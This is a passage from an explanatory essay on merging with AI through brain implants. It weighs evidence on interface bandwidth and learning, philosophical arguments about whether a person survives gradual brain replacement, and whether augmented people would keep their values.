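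If thinking itself runs at about this rate, more electrodes will soon stop helping. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "bandwidth": how many neural signals a device can record, how much a computer can decode from them, and how fast a person can form and confirm something she means to express. Recording more signals doesn't bring an equal gain in how fast she can do this. Jiang repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of channels may be about as fast as a phone call.

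Confirmation would become a bigger problem as decoders improved. A better device might detect words Ruth is reading silently, words she considered and rejected, and irritation she doesn't want to share. If all of that went straight to the AI, the link would be very fast, but it would carry much that she hadn't decided to say. If she had to approve each item, the link would again be limited by her speed. Predictive software can save her some of this work, though it may then be unclear whether she or the software is choosing.

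In a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second, because the estimate leaves out the continuous and mostly unconscious work of controlling the body. A person carrying a full cup across a crowded room makes many fine adjustments without choosing any of them. Jiang's answer to this sort of objection is that the estimate covers only the choices. Turning a face of the cube is a small decision, and the spinal cord, the muscles and the cube's mechanism handle the details.

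Both sides may be right. A device that tapped into the control of movement could run a robotic body at far more than 10 bits a second. That would be wonderful for someone who is paralysed, but Musk wants people to exchange thoughts with an AI, and for that the relevant rate is the much slower one at which people make decisions.

The case against Musk still has a gap. Every estimate comes from what people did with ordinary bodies on set tasks, and Jiang accepts that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. Ruth might see the shape of an experiment all at once and need ten minutes to describe it. Perhaps an interface could convey the whole idea, or perhaps she works out most of it while describing it and has no finished idea to transmit before then. Current experiments don't settle this, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a thousand times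 as many electrodes would let her think, or even talk, a thousand times faster.

### Brains learn along familiar lines

Ruth could try to adapt to a faster interface, since people learn to use many strange tools. But some brain signals are much harder to learn than others.

If you record two neurons, you can plot each moment as a dot, with one neuron's activity on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. If the two always rise and fall together, the dots lie along a diagonal line. A decoder that moves a cursor when both neurons are active will be easy to use. One that needs the first neuron to be active while the second is quiet requires a pattern far from the line, which the brain may never have produced. With a hundred neurons there are a hundred axes, but the dots still cluster on a much simpler shape, which neuroscientists call the neural manifold.

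In 2014, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu, Steven Chase and their colleagues tested this with monkeys that moved a cursor using a BCI. The researchers changed the decoder so that the monkeys had to use new patterns of activity. The monkeys learned when the new patterns lay within the existing manifold but had great difficulty when the patterns lay outside it, according to University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026). Later work on monkeys suggests that in the short term they reuse patterns they already have for different movements, and don't form new patterns even inside the manifold.

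In 2026 Erica Busch and colleagues at Yale and the Université de Montréal published the first such test in people, in *Nature Neuroscience*. Healthy young adults lay in an MRI scanner and steered a video-game character through an arena. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts* describes four sessions. In the first, participants used a joystick while the team recorded activity in regions involved in navigation, and an algorithm worked out each person's manifold. In the remaining three they had no joystick and tried to steer by brain activity alone, through three different mappings:

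- The first mapping used the strongest natural pattern in that person's activity.
- The second used a weaker pattern that was still natural for her.
- The third required activity that her brain didn't normally produce.

Participants learned both natural mappings in less than an hour of training, the first one rapidly, but made no progress on the third mapping in the same time. Earlier interfaces based on MRI often needed as many as ten long sessions, and about a third of users never gained control. The Yale team thinks many of those users were trying to produce signals that didn't suit their brains.

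The Brighter Side of News' *New brain-computer interface lets users control a video game with their thoughts* lists several of the study's limits. The scanner gave an update only every two seconds, and the participants were all young and healthy, not patients. MRI also tracks blood flow, which changes much more slowly than neurons spike. And people who fail to learn something in an hour may still learn it with more time. Monkeys given a few weeks of practice can learn to use even a randomly constructed decoder. Batista himself describes breaking up old ensembles of neurons and building new ones as "a slow, gradual process", so he doesn't rule it out.

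Learning also affects more of the brain than the device records. In the human study published in *Nature Neuroscience*, activity shifted across wider networks as people improved. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* reports a similar result. When researchers changed how a BCI cursor responded, neurons that did not control the cursor also adapted, while keeping their usual relationships with one another.

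An interface that fits the patterns of activity Ruth's brain already has could become natural within an afternoon, and it would disturb her relatively little. But a superintelligence probably won't organise its knowledge the way her brain does. To use that knowledge directly, she would need a translator, which would leave the AI's thinking outside her own, or she would have to develop the patterns that are hardest for her brain to learn.

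### Putting information into the brain

Recording is easier than sending information in. The most successful device for sending information in is the cochlear implant, which hundreds of thousands of people use. A microphone picks up sound, a processor divides it into frequency bands, and electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve. The implant works with few electrodes because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, so engineers know roughly which frequencies each electrode should convey. Users have to learn to make sense of the signal. Many come to follow speech in a quiet room, but background noise and music remain difficult.

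Touch is less advanced. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through a BCI. When the robotic hand touched something, they stimulated the part of his brain that normally registers touch in his own hand. With this feedback, he picked up and moved objects in about half the time. Jiang cites the experiment as evidence that better interfaces can give people signals in time to use them.

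Memories have no such convenient map. Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the best-known attempt in 2018, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. The team recorded each patient's brain activity while he successfully remembered something, built a model of it, and then stimulated the hippocampus in the matching pattern during new tasks. Recall improved by more than a third over the patients' own baseline, though many people with this kind of epilepsy have poor memories to begin with. The device strengthened the storage of things the patients had just seen, but didn't supply any memories of its own.

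Researchers can also change brain activity without stimulation. Neuroscience News' *Can We Program the Brain to Learn Without Teaching?* reports on an experiment by Iordan and colleagues, in which people in an MRI scanner saw feedback that changed from second to second with their brain activity. The feedback nudged their brains towards a new way of representing certain visual objects, and the researchers then measured the effect on behaviour. They describe the technique as writing a pattern into the brain, but it altered how people processed some shapes, which is much more limited than giving them knowledge.

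A skill would be harder still to install. If engineers copied the activity of a concert pianist's motor cortex into Ruth's brain, the commands would be meant for the pianist's hands. Ruth would have different fingers and reflexes, and no experience of correcting the pianist's mistakes. Jiang concludes that stimulation may speed up practice but can't replace it, at least for skills that involve the body. He leaves open whether a device could ever write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

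### Has an interface made anyone smarter?

Nobody has shown that a brain implant raises a healthy person's general ability to think. This is partly because few trials have tested healthy people. Nearly all implant trials recruit people with serious disabilities or illnesses, because it is hard to justify brain surgery on someone who doesn't need it.

The results closest to enhancement are narrow. Nick can apparently point at squares slightly faster than a typical mouse user. Hampson's patients remembered more with stimulation than without it, but they were compared only with themselves. The Yale volunteers were healthy, and they learned to use a scanner the size of a small car to do something they had already done with a joystick. For decades, researchers have also passed weak currents through the scalps of healthy volunteers to try to improve memory or attention, with small and inconsistent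 effects. These findings fit RAND's negative verdict on commercial interfaces.

If Ruth had Neuralink's implant today, she could send her AI assistant 40 words a minute at best. She can already speak to it three times as fast, and she reads its answers faster than any existing device could send them to her brain.

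## Would the same person survive gradual augmentation?

Today's implants record from only a small patch of brain, so few people doubt that the patient is the same person after the operation. Advocates of merging have much larger changes in mind. Moravec's robot surgeon leaves no living brain tissue, and Chalmers thinks people would have to go that far to keep pace with machines. Ruth gains a great deal from this process if the mind at the end is still her. If it only remembers being her, she died during the process and its successes don't benefit her.

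When a friend says that Ruth hasn't been the same person since her divorce, he means that her character has changed. He still expects her to repay the money she owes him. Patients who say they feel like someone else after a brain implant usually mean this too. Whether Ruth survives is a separate question, about whether anyone in the future will be Ruth, however much she has changed. Likeness doesn't settle that question. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

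### What a person might be

The philosopher Susan Schneider sets out the main theories of personal identity in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. According to the psychological continuity theory, a woman at sixty is the same person she was at six because a chain of memories, intentions and traits connects them. In principle, that chain could continue in any material.

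Many transhumanists, including Kurzweil and Bostrom, prefer a view called patternism. They think of the mind as a program that the brain runs, and of the person as the pattern of processing, which includes how she perceives, reasons and directs her attention as well as what she remembers. Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years while the water changes every moment. He also says that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, which is an exaggeration. Most neurons in the cortex keep the same DNA for life, though much of the brain's other material does turn over.

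Brain-based materialists think that a person is her brain and body, and that her thinking can't move to anything else. This view is more plausible if she is a living organ that renews itself with the same kind of tissue, rather than a particular set of atoms, because her atoms were replaced as she grew up and she survived. On this version, replacing her tissue with silicon wouldn't count as renewal, because silicon is a different kind of material.

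Defenders of the no-self view, which has roots in Buddhism and David Hume, think there are thoughts and experiences but nobody who has them. On this view, an upgrade can't end a self because there was never a self to end. Someone who believes this might still want a superintelligent successor because she thinks the world would be better with such minds in it.

| If Ruth is essentially... | An implant added to an intact brain | Gradual replacement | A scan that destroys the brain and starts an upload |
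|---|---|---|---|
| a chain of psychological links | She survives unless it breaks too many links at once | She survives if the chain holds | She probably survives, if the upload is conscious and there is only one |
| a pattern of processing | She survives if the pattern stays essentially the same | She survives on the same condition | She survives |
| a living brain | She survives | She dies at some point on the way | She dies |
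| nothing, because there are no selves | There was nobody to survive | There was nobody to survive | There was nobody to survive |

Some people believe instead that a person is a soul. If they are right, Ruth would need to know whether her soul would stay with an altered brain, and nobody knows how to find out.

Philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Respondents also considered a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy of her elsewhere from new matter, and 38% thought she survives while 31% thought she dies. Among those with a psychological view, 67% thought she survives, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

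### The man who came out of the scanner

Schneider takes her argument against patternism from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. A company called Immortex offers to copy the configuration of his brain into an android, which will take over his legal identity and possessions while the original Jake retires to a colony on the moon. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up as the android. A few seconds later, a doctor tells him he can come out. He pats his chest, finds it soft, and realises that he is still the original Jake and still has the tumour.

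Patternists believe that having the same pattern is enough to be the same person. The android and the man in the scanner both have Jake's pattern, so both would be Jake, and therefore one person. But they aren't one person, since only one of them has a tumour. Schneider concludes that sharing a pattern doesn't make two beings the same person, just as it doesn't for identical twins. The android's sincere belief that it is Jake doesn't prove that it is, because any good copy would believe the same. Later in the novel, numerous copies are all convinced that they are the original.

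Schneider allows that the pattern may still be necessary for being Jake, but suggests that he also needs continuity through space and time. When you go out to get the post, you pass through every point along the way, and a graph of your position over your whole life would be one unbroken line. The man who leaves the scanner and flies to the moon continues Jake's line. For the android to be Jake, the line would have to stop in the scanner and instantly start again somewhere else. Under this requirement, the man is Jake and the android is somebody new, as Jake himself realises in the scanner.

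The requirement also rules out uploading by scan, even when no duplicate exists. If Immortex had destroyed Jake's brain during the scan, nobody would be left to dispute the android's claim to be Jake, but the line from Jake to the android would still have a gap. In a chapter of Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito's *The Mind-Technology Problem*, Schneider and Joseph Corabi give the example of Fernando, whose brain goes through a scanner in Siena and whose upload starts up almost instantly in Washington. Only information about Fernando crosses the Atlantic, not Fernando himself. A customer who understood this would buy an upload only if she wanted a replacement for herself.

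Chalmers replies that some objects do move from one place to another without passing through the places in between. Yale University moved between towns in the early eighteenth century, and if a decree made the move official, the university moved in this way. Schneider and Corabi answer that universities exist by convention, so people can more or less decide where one is, and that a human being isn't like that. Chalmers had anticipated an objection of this kind. Schneider and Corabi intend their argument to work even if people are purely material, and in that case he sees no reason why a person should obey a stricter rule than a database, which engineers can move between machines.

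A patternist could instead say that Jake survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On this view, the man is Jake while he lives, but the android would have been Jake if the man had died in the scanner. This is consistent, but it makes Jake's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If a technician forgot to destroy the original brain, the android would not be Jake, even though the android itself would be exactly the same.

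### One per cent a month

During gradual replacement, one brain stays in one head and keeps its pattern throughout. There is no second Jake and no jump, so Ruth could accept every conclusion Schneider draws from *Mindscan* and still expect to survive the replacement.

Chalmers argues that the same person would survive. He imagines tiny devices that each attach to a neuron, learn to do what it does, and take its place. In his example, these devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, so after a hundred months it is entirely artificial. It is natural to say that Dave after one month is still Dave. If Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one, and so on, then the artificial Dave is Dave too, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Anyone who rejects this has to say that Dave died in a particular month. If the steps are small enough, they have to say that replacing a single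 neuron killed him, even though ordinary people lose neurons without dying.

The obvious objection is that a similar argument would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain remains. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, so that the Dave of one month largely survives as the Dave of the next, but less so as the Dave of later months. Dave would then die slowly, over about eight years. Chalmers accepts that this view is possible but finds it hard to believe. He doesn't see why we should call it a slow death when we could say that Dave existed throughout, and he points out that, by the same reasoning, the normal turnover of matter in our brains might be killing us. Brain-based materialists have a good answer to that last point, which is that normal turnover replaces living tissue with living tissue, so it isn't a precedent for silicon.

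Corabi and Schneider doubt that gradual replacement avoids an abrupt jump. They think there must be a dramatic moment when a computer assembles the data and the new system comes into being. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the process. The brain goes from fully biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and works the whole time, so nobody ever builds a person out of stored data. Corabi and Schneider also imagine gradually uploading someone to two places at once, which would bring back the problem of duplicates. Chalmers replies that if both sets of new parts stay connected to the brain, they belong to a single system. If they are later separated, he would compare it to slowly splitting a brain in two while its owner is awake, which is a puzzle with or without uploading.

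Speed is a more serious problem. If Dave survives a change that takes a hundred months, he presumably survives one that takes a day, or a minute. Chalmers uses this to argue that Dave might survive having his whole brain replaced in an instant. But someone who is sure that instant replacement is death can just as well reason in the other direction and conclude that slow replacement is death too. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that we have to be optimistic about both gradual replacement and scanning, or about neither.

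Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, is optimistic that a person could survive gradual replacement of the brain, but not sudden replacement of the whole brain. If mechanics replace your car's parts one by one over the years, you still have your car, but if they scrap it overnight and build the same model out of new parts, you have a different one. Weber thinks the difference depends on how far an object's present state results from its own earlier states, which he calls immanent causation, rather than on speed itself. Most of what a brain does after a small replacement still comes from what it was doing before, but hardly any of it does after a sudden and complete one. Weber also uses this to explain why putting all the original matter of a crumbled Michelangelo statue back in place would produce only a replica.

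If Weber is right, Ruth survives only if the old tissue and the new parts work together for long enough at each stage, and someone who rushed the replacement to catch up with AI might die as a result. His view can be coherent without an exact safe speed, since nobody can say exactly how many new parts turn a repaired car into a new one. But Ruth would want to know roughly what speed is dangerous, and Weber would have trouble telling her.

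Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and says he would be happy to undergo it. He would hesitate to have a scan that destroyed his brain.

### Could artificial parts support consciousness?

If artificial parts can do the work of neurons without producing experience, gradually replacing Ruth's neurons would end with a machine that talks like her but feels nothing. Schneider takes this possibility seriously, and she and Corabi point out that it could stop a merger early. Attention and working memory seem to belong to the brain systems that underlie consciousness. If chips can't replace those systems, Ruth can have artificial parts only for the brain's unconscious work, and her slow conscious thinking will limit her however fast the rest becomes.

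Chalmers's reply is known as the fading qualia argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Suppose perfect substitutes replace Ruth's neurons one at a time. Her experience might vanish suddenly, fade, or stay as it was. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end a rich conscious life, which is hard to believe. If it faded, at some point she would see only in black and white but still describe the red stain on a slide and believe every word. She would be completely wrong about her own experience even though her brain was working exactly as before. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that her experience would stay as it was.

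A critic can accept every step of the argument except the last. The substitutes by definition produce the same behaviour as the neurons did, so Ruth would say "I can still see red" whether or not she saw anything, and her saying so isn't evidence that she can. People can also be badly mistaken about their experience, as when patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But those patients walk into furniture, so their brains clearly aren't working as before, which makes them a poor model for Ruth. Chalmers's argument remains a judgement about which story is hardest to believe. He concedes that it is logically possible for replacement to turn everyone into unconscious machines without anyone noticing.

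### Direct links and long chains

Dave's new circuits do exactly what his neurons did, so he becomes no cleverer and behaves as he would have anyway. Ruth wants parts that do more than her neurons, which will change the pattern as well as the material. Chalmers thinks she could survive even a complete overhaul of her mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity from each stage to the next.

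Others are less sure. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines adding a chip for working memory, years later another that connects you to the internet, and then more and more, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Her own modified version of patternism doesn't answer the question. It draws no principled line between uploading and the small, gradual enhancements that people presumably survive, as *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out. Schneider and Corabi allow that even one neural prosthesis might be too great a break for the person to survive.

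The most useful tools for this problem are two easily confused relations that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as Ruth remembering her first day in the laboratory, carrying out a plan she made last year, or still having the temper she had as a student. She can have many or few such links to an earlier self. Parfit calls two selves strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Ruth at sixty may remember almost nothing of being six, but she is psychologically continuous with that child because on each day in between she was strongly connected to herself the day before.

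Small losses add up here just as they would with Ruth's concern for laboratory animals. Suppose that each upgrade keeps 99% of whatever direct links to the original Ruth are still there. After n upgrades, the share that remains is

0.99ⁿ

which is 90% after ten upgrades and just under 50% after sixty-nine. After 230 it is about 10%. At four upgrades a year, she would pass the halfway point in a little over seventeen years. Yet she would always share 99% of these links with the Ruth of one upgrade before. By Parfit's measure, Ruth after sixty-nine upgrades is still continuous with the original but no longer strongly connected to her.

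This simple model counts every link equally, though forgetting a telephone number is surely less of a loss than forgetting a daughter, and changes in what Ruth cares about may matter more than either. It also leaves out the new links that each version of Ruth forms with the next, which give every version a full mental life. An advocate of merging will say that the same thing happens to everyone who grows up, and that we don't regard growing up as a death. That is a fair reply if the question is whether Ruth survives. It is less comforting if she agreed to the upgrades because she wanted the woman she is now, with her memories and plans, to be there in the future.

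Gradual augmentation therefore keeps the path unbroken, avoids duplicates, and preserves the chain as long as no single step is too big. But it doesn't keep the last link similar to the first. It also wouldn't help Ruth survive if she is essentially a living brain, or if the new parts can't support experience.

### Does it matter whether she is still Ruth?

Parfit would tell Ruth that she is worrying about the wrong thing. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains why with the example of an upload. Suppose a process moves all of your psychological states to one computer, and that this counts as surviving. Now suppose it also moves them to a second computer. The two uploads can't both be you, because they aren't each other, and neither has a better claim, so on Parfit's theory neither is you. But it would be absurd to welcome the single upload and dread the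 double one, since the first computer holds the same mind in both cases. Parfit concludes that identity wasn't what you cared about in the single case.

His other reason is that identity can be a matter of decision. Historians can know everything about the Norman conquest and still disagree about whether England after 1066 was the same nation, because the answer depends on how much continuity they require. Parfit thinks people are like nations in this respect. If surgeons replaced half of Ruth's brain with circuits, we could know everything about what she remembered and how she behaved afterwards, and whether she was still Ruth would then be a question about how to use a word. Most of us can't believe this about ourselves. It seems that Ruth either will or won't wake up from the operation, with nothing in between. Parfit thinks that would be true only if we had something like an indivisible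 soul, and he doesn't believe we do.

Parfit thinks the links themselves are what remains worth caring about. In his view, it is reasonable to want someone in the future to remember your life and finish your work, but this deserves less concern than people usually have for their own survival, and less still as the links weaken. On this view, the first Ruth has some reason to care what happens to the Ruth who exists sixty-nine upgrades later, but much less than if she thought of that woman simply as herself.

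Weir thinks this leaves transhumanists with a dilemma. They want to live on as enhanced beings, and that wish makes sense only if survival is as deep and important as it seems. But to argue that survival is possible, they treat a person as a pattern or a set of psychological links. If that view is right, Parfit's reasoning suggests that survival isn't very important.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who promotes merging as a way to live forever. It is less serious for someone who mainly hopes that human memories and projects will continue into a world of powerful machines, because the links are enough for her. Chalmers has some sympathy with a more extreme view, that no relation between present and future selves gives us special reason for this kind of concern, but he says he would still find the concern impossible to abandon. If Ruth is like him, she will keep worrying about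 whether it will be her, whatever she concludes about Parfit.

### When an AI holds some of the links

These thought experiments replace brain parts with circuits that add no ideas, whereas an AI-assisted interface could supply Ruth with memories, conclusions and even intentions.

Facal, in *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, argues that the usual psychological tests of identity could disagree about an augmented person. Suppose Ruth's interface lets her reliably recall any day of her life. Her continuity of memory looks excellent, perhaps better than before. But suppose the AI also forms an intention to drop one vaccine and start on another, and she adopts it without reflection. She now intends to switch, but her earlier reasons have very little to do with why. Facal suggests that it shouldn't matter whether neurons or a computer store a memory, as long as it functions as a memory. For beliefs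 and intentions, he would ask whether they belong to a stable structure that a single agent endorses.

Facal's test captures what seems wrong in the example, but it may be too strict as a condition of survival. People absorb opinions from parents, colleagues and advertisements without reflecting on them, and they remain the same people. The test may work better as a measure of how far a person's life is still her own, which can decline even when she has undoubtedly survived.

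Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, find a similar tension in devices that record a person's life from her own point of view and edit the recordings. Such a device could strengthen continuity by recovering experiences she would otherwise lose. But some philosophers think a person also has to make her life into a story, and a device that arranges the recordings does part of that for her. Turner and Schneider don't decide whether her identity suffers. On one reading of the theory, she only needs to be able to give an account of her life, even if someone or something else first put it together.

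If devices like these already hold part of a person's mind, she may be uploading without any surgery. Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner develop this idea from the extended mind thesis in a chapter of Clowes and colleagues' volume. Someone who keeps her plans and memories on her phone doesn't need to scan them, because they are already digital. As she relies on the phone more over the years, more of her mind is outside her head, without the kind of jump Schneider objects to. Schneider and Corabi reply that a phone has far fewer connections with the brain than the brain has within itself. A heart-rate app, for example, takes in one kind of signal and displays a number. They are right about present devices, since Ruth's phone will still hold her notes after her brain dies but won't continue her thinking. Their reply would be much weaker against a dense two-way implant.

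### What experiments could settle

Before Ruth agreed to any upgrade, researchers could test whether an artificial part does what the tissue did, which Chalmers has to assume. They could also measure how much of a person's memory and character remains after each upgrade, as long as they compare that person with a record made before the first one. If each upgrade kept only 90% of the direct links of memory and character, fewer than half would remain after seven.

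Turner and Schneider think that experiments could also provide evidence about consciousness. Schneider proposes a "chip test", in which doctors replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of experience with a chip and see whether the patient reports losing that aspect. If patients reported a loss with every kind of chip, that would be good evidence that chips are the wrong material for consciousness. A success would be harder to interpret, because a chip that copied the tissue perfectly would produce the same reports whether or not the experience was there. The fading qualia argument has the same problem.

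Researchers have proposed imperfect tests for consciousness, but none for whether someone remains the same person. Turner and Schneider note that a person, her upload and her exact duplicate would behave alike, and each would probably believe she was the original. Chalmers predicts that once people see friends and relatives emerge from gradual uploading, most will accept it as survival. He is probably right, but they would find a copy just as convincing. Their acceptance would change the law and the market for implants, but it would not show that anyone had survived.

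Turner and Schneider propose that regulators make companies tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as companies must disclose medical risks. Their model is genetic testing, for which many American medical centres have patients see a counsellor first. A counsellor could tell Ruth how much previous customers remembered and whether they reported any change in what they saw or felt, but not whether the people who gave those answers were the same ones who had signed the consent forms.

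## Would augmented people keep human values?

People disagree about values, so augmented people have no single set of human values to keep. Ruth avoids animal experiments, while some of her colleagues see nothing wrong with them, and both views are human. Values also change without implants. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did, and few people would call that change a loss. Advocates of merging need a reason to expect that values will change because people have learned something, rather than just wear away.

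*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use an AI assistant, reserves the word "values" for guiding principles that hold across many situations and shape how a person judges them. By this definition, an implant that made Ruth stop caring whether an animal is in pain would change her values, but one that only made her prefer tea to coffee would not.

### Which changes are losses?

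Asking whether Ruth would have accepted a change beforehand rules out a device that dulls her distress, but it also gives her earlier self a veto, and people's earlier selves are sometimes wrong. If a prejudiced man in 1958 were told that his daughter would marry someone of another race, and that he would get to know his son-in-law and stop minding, he might well refuse that future even though it would be an improvement.

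We can judge whether someone's values have drifted by asking what her change of opinion depends on. Suppose Ruth reads the studies on monkeys and concludes that they suffer less than she thought. Had the studies found more suffering, she would have kept her objection. A device that dulls her distress would give her the same new opinion whatever the studies found. Her opinion would then not depend on the facts about monkeys, which is a good sign that her values have drifted.

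Many ordinary values fail this test too. Children take on their parents' religion, and would have taken on a different one from different parents. But they can reconsider it as adults, after meeting people from other backgrounds. An upgrade might alter the judgment a person needs to reconsider their values.

That makes the upgraded Ruth's approval weak evidence that her values are sound. Suppose she would be pleased with 95% of the upgrades that leave her values sound and 90% of those that damage them, because the damage usually removes whatever would have made her object. If a doctor thought the two kinds equally likely and then heard that Ruth was pleased, his confidence that her values were sound should rise from 50% to only about 51%. A complaint would be stronger evidence, because she would complain about 5% of the sound upgrades and 10% of the damaging ones. After hearing one, the doctor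 should think it twice as likely that the upgrade had damaged her values as that it had left them sound.

Ruth's earlier self could ensure the outcome by binding her later self. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, which he does in middle age. Ruth could do something similar by locking her present values into her implant. The lock would preserve her concern for animals, but it would also keep her from correcting her present mistakes as she learned more.

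### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why choices like Ruth's can't be made in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. Some experiences teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way, as when a person blind from birth first sees colour. Some also change what you care about most. When an experience does both, you can't tell beforehand how good it would be, and you don't know whether to judge it by your present preferences or by the ones you would have afterwards.

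Paul imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say that they love it and that you can't understand it until you try. They may be right, but becoming a vampire changes what people enjoy, so they would probably say this even if their lives would seem horrible to you now. Her most discussed real case is having a child.

She suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what their new lives and preferences would be. That desire may be a good reason to have a child, but it's little help to people who want to preserve their values, because choosing for the sake of discovery means agreeing to let those values change.

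Small steps help by letting Ruth try a little of the experience before she has more of it, but they don't settle which set of preferences should count. Outside observers can offer some help because they haven't been altered. They can't feel what she feels, but they can count the animals her laboratory uses and ask whether she still reads the welfare studies.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

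The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks Ruth should judge by the values she has now. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not another. Becoming posthuman might therefore be bad for us even if posthumans have very good lives.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate enhancements, which raise abilities to a level within or just beyond what humans can now reach, but rejects radical ones, which go far beyond it. Brennan (2023) explains in *Weak transhumanism* that Agar thinks radical enhancement would transform the standards by which a person evaluates her life. Her earlier experiences and achievements would come to seem boring and irrelevant, and she would forget them more easily because they no longer mattered to her.

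Ruth has spent twenty years working on malaria vaccines. An enhanced Ruth who could solve such a problem in an afternoon might find her old notebooks elementary. She would be content, but the present Ruth would be giving up much of what makes her life worthwhile in exchange for goods she can't yet appreciate.

The comparison with a child's sums also suggests an objection to Agar's view. A five-year-old who judged adulthood by her current standards would see a life with little play and a lot of work, and might refuse to grow up. That would be a mistake, so a person's current standards aren't always a reliable guide to whether she should change. A defender of Agar can answer that a child's values are still forming, while Ruth has built her life around settled projects. That seems right, but it limits the argument to adults.

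### One moderate step per generation

Brennan builds his reply on this gap. He finds Agar's objections compelling against an unenhanced adult who takes one enormous leap, and proposes that each generation should make only a moderate improvement. People would live with it until it became normal, then decide whether to make another. After enough generations, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, though nobody would have gone through a radical change. He calls this weak transhumanism and attaches conditions:

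- The effect on any one person must be moderate compared with her own baseline, which nobody would measure before the age of two.
- Later generations must receive some of the accumulated enhancements before birth or in infancy.
- Each generation must have a say in whether to continue and must be able to withdraw.
- If the only next step available is a radical one, people should not take it.

This largely answers Agar's worry about individuals, but partly by changing who gets the upgrades. A baby loses no values because she has hardly any yet, which isn't the same as preserving someone's values. Brennan concedes that humanity as a whole could lose something, since radically enhanced people might feel as little connection with us as we do with *Homo erectus*. He replies that people would accept this loss to better themselves, and could stop if the evidence showed that they were worse off. But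 by then enhanced people would be judging the evidence, so a whole society could have Ruth's problem with the bathroom scale.

The scheme also fits badly with the argument for merging. Fifty steps, at one every twenty-five years, would take more than a thousand years, but Pugnet thinks people have only a short time to set the terms with AI. Ruth's twenty years of upgrades would break Brennan's first condition. Each upgrade might be small, but together they would take her far from her adult baseline.

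Brennan favors gradual enhancement but allows one exception, for an unenhanced person who wants to catch up quickly after society has left her behind. She may do so after a careful assessment like those some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. He thinks that such a rapid change could make her lose her identity, and describes it as choosing to "psychologically euthanise" herself.

### Could posthuman values be better?

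Bostrom (2008) is much more hopeful. He argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. He defines a posthuman as someone whose capacity for health, thought or emotion is far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He asks the reader to imagine becoming posthuman gradually, first with better health and a clearer mind, and later with a depth of feeling and understanding that nobody now has.

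In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom describes human nature as a "half-baked beginning" that people can learn to reshape. He argues that posthuman goods can be good for us, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. For example, your present brain might be unable to appreciate some posthuman form of music, but that music could still be one of your values now because you would want it if you could hear it properly.

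In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord ask people who think it would be bad to raise some human trait whether it would be good to lower it. Those who object to both should explain why the present level is best. For example, someone who opposes any change in how much people care about strangers has to explain why evolution and history got the amount exactly right. This is a good argument against treating every change as damage, but Ruth might answer that she has built her life around her present values, which is a reason to be careful with them even if they aren't the best possible.

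Lewis's theory requires Ruth to want the new music as a result of knowing it and thinking clearly, so a device that merely made her crave it wouldn't meet the standard. But the two cases could look the same from the outside. Bostrom's 2008 essay opens with the philosopher Berkeley's remark that if we knew what it was to be an angel for an hour, we would return to this world with loathing. The hour might show us how poor our lives are, or it might spoil us for lives that were perfectly good. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010) raises the same doubt. In it, a possible future self describes how good its life is and hopes the reader will become it. Like Paul's vampires, that self is praising a life it already has.

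### Steady pushes and random changes

Small losses add up when they all go the same way. If each of fifty upgrades cut the weight Ruth gives to animal suffering by 2%, about 36% of it would remain. Suppose instead that each upgrade changes the weight by 2% at random, up as often as down. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical distance from where she started grows only with the square root of the number of upgrades:

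2% × √50 ≈ 14%

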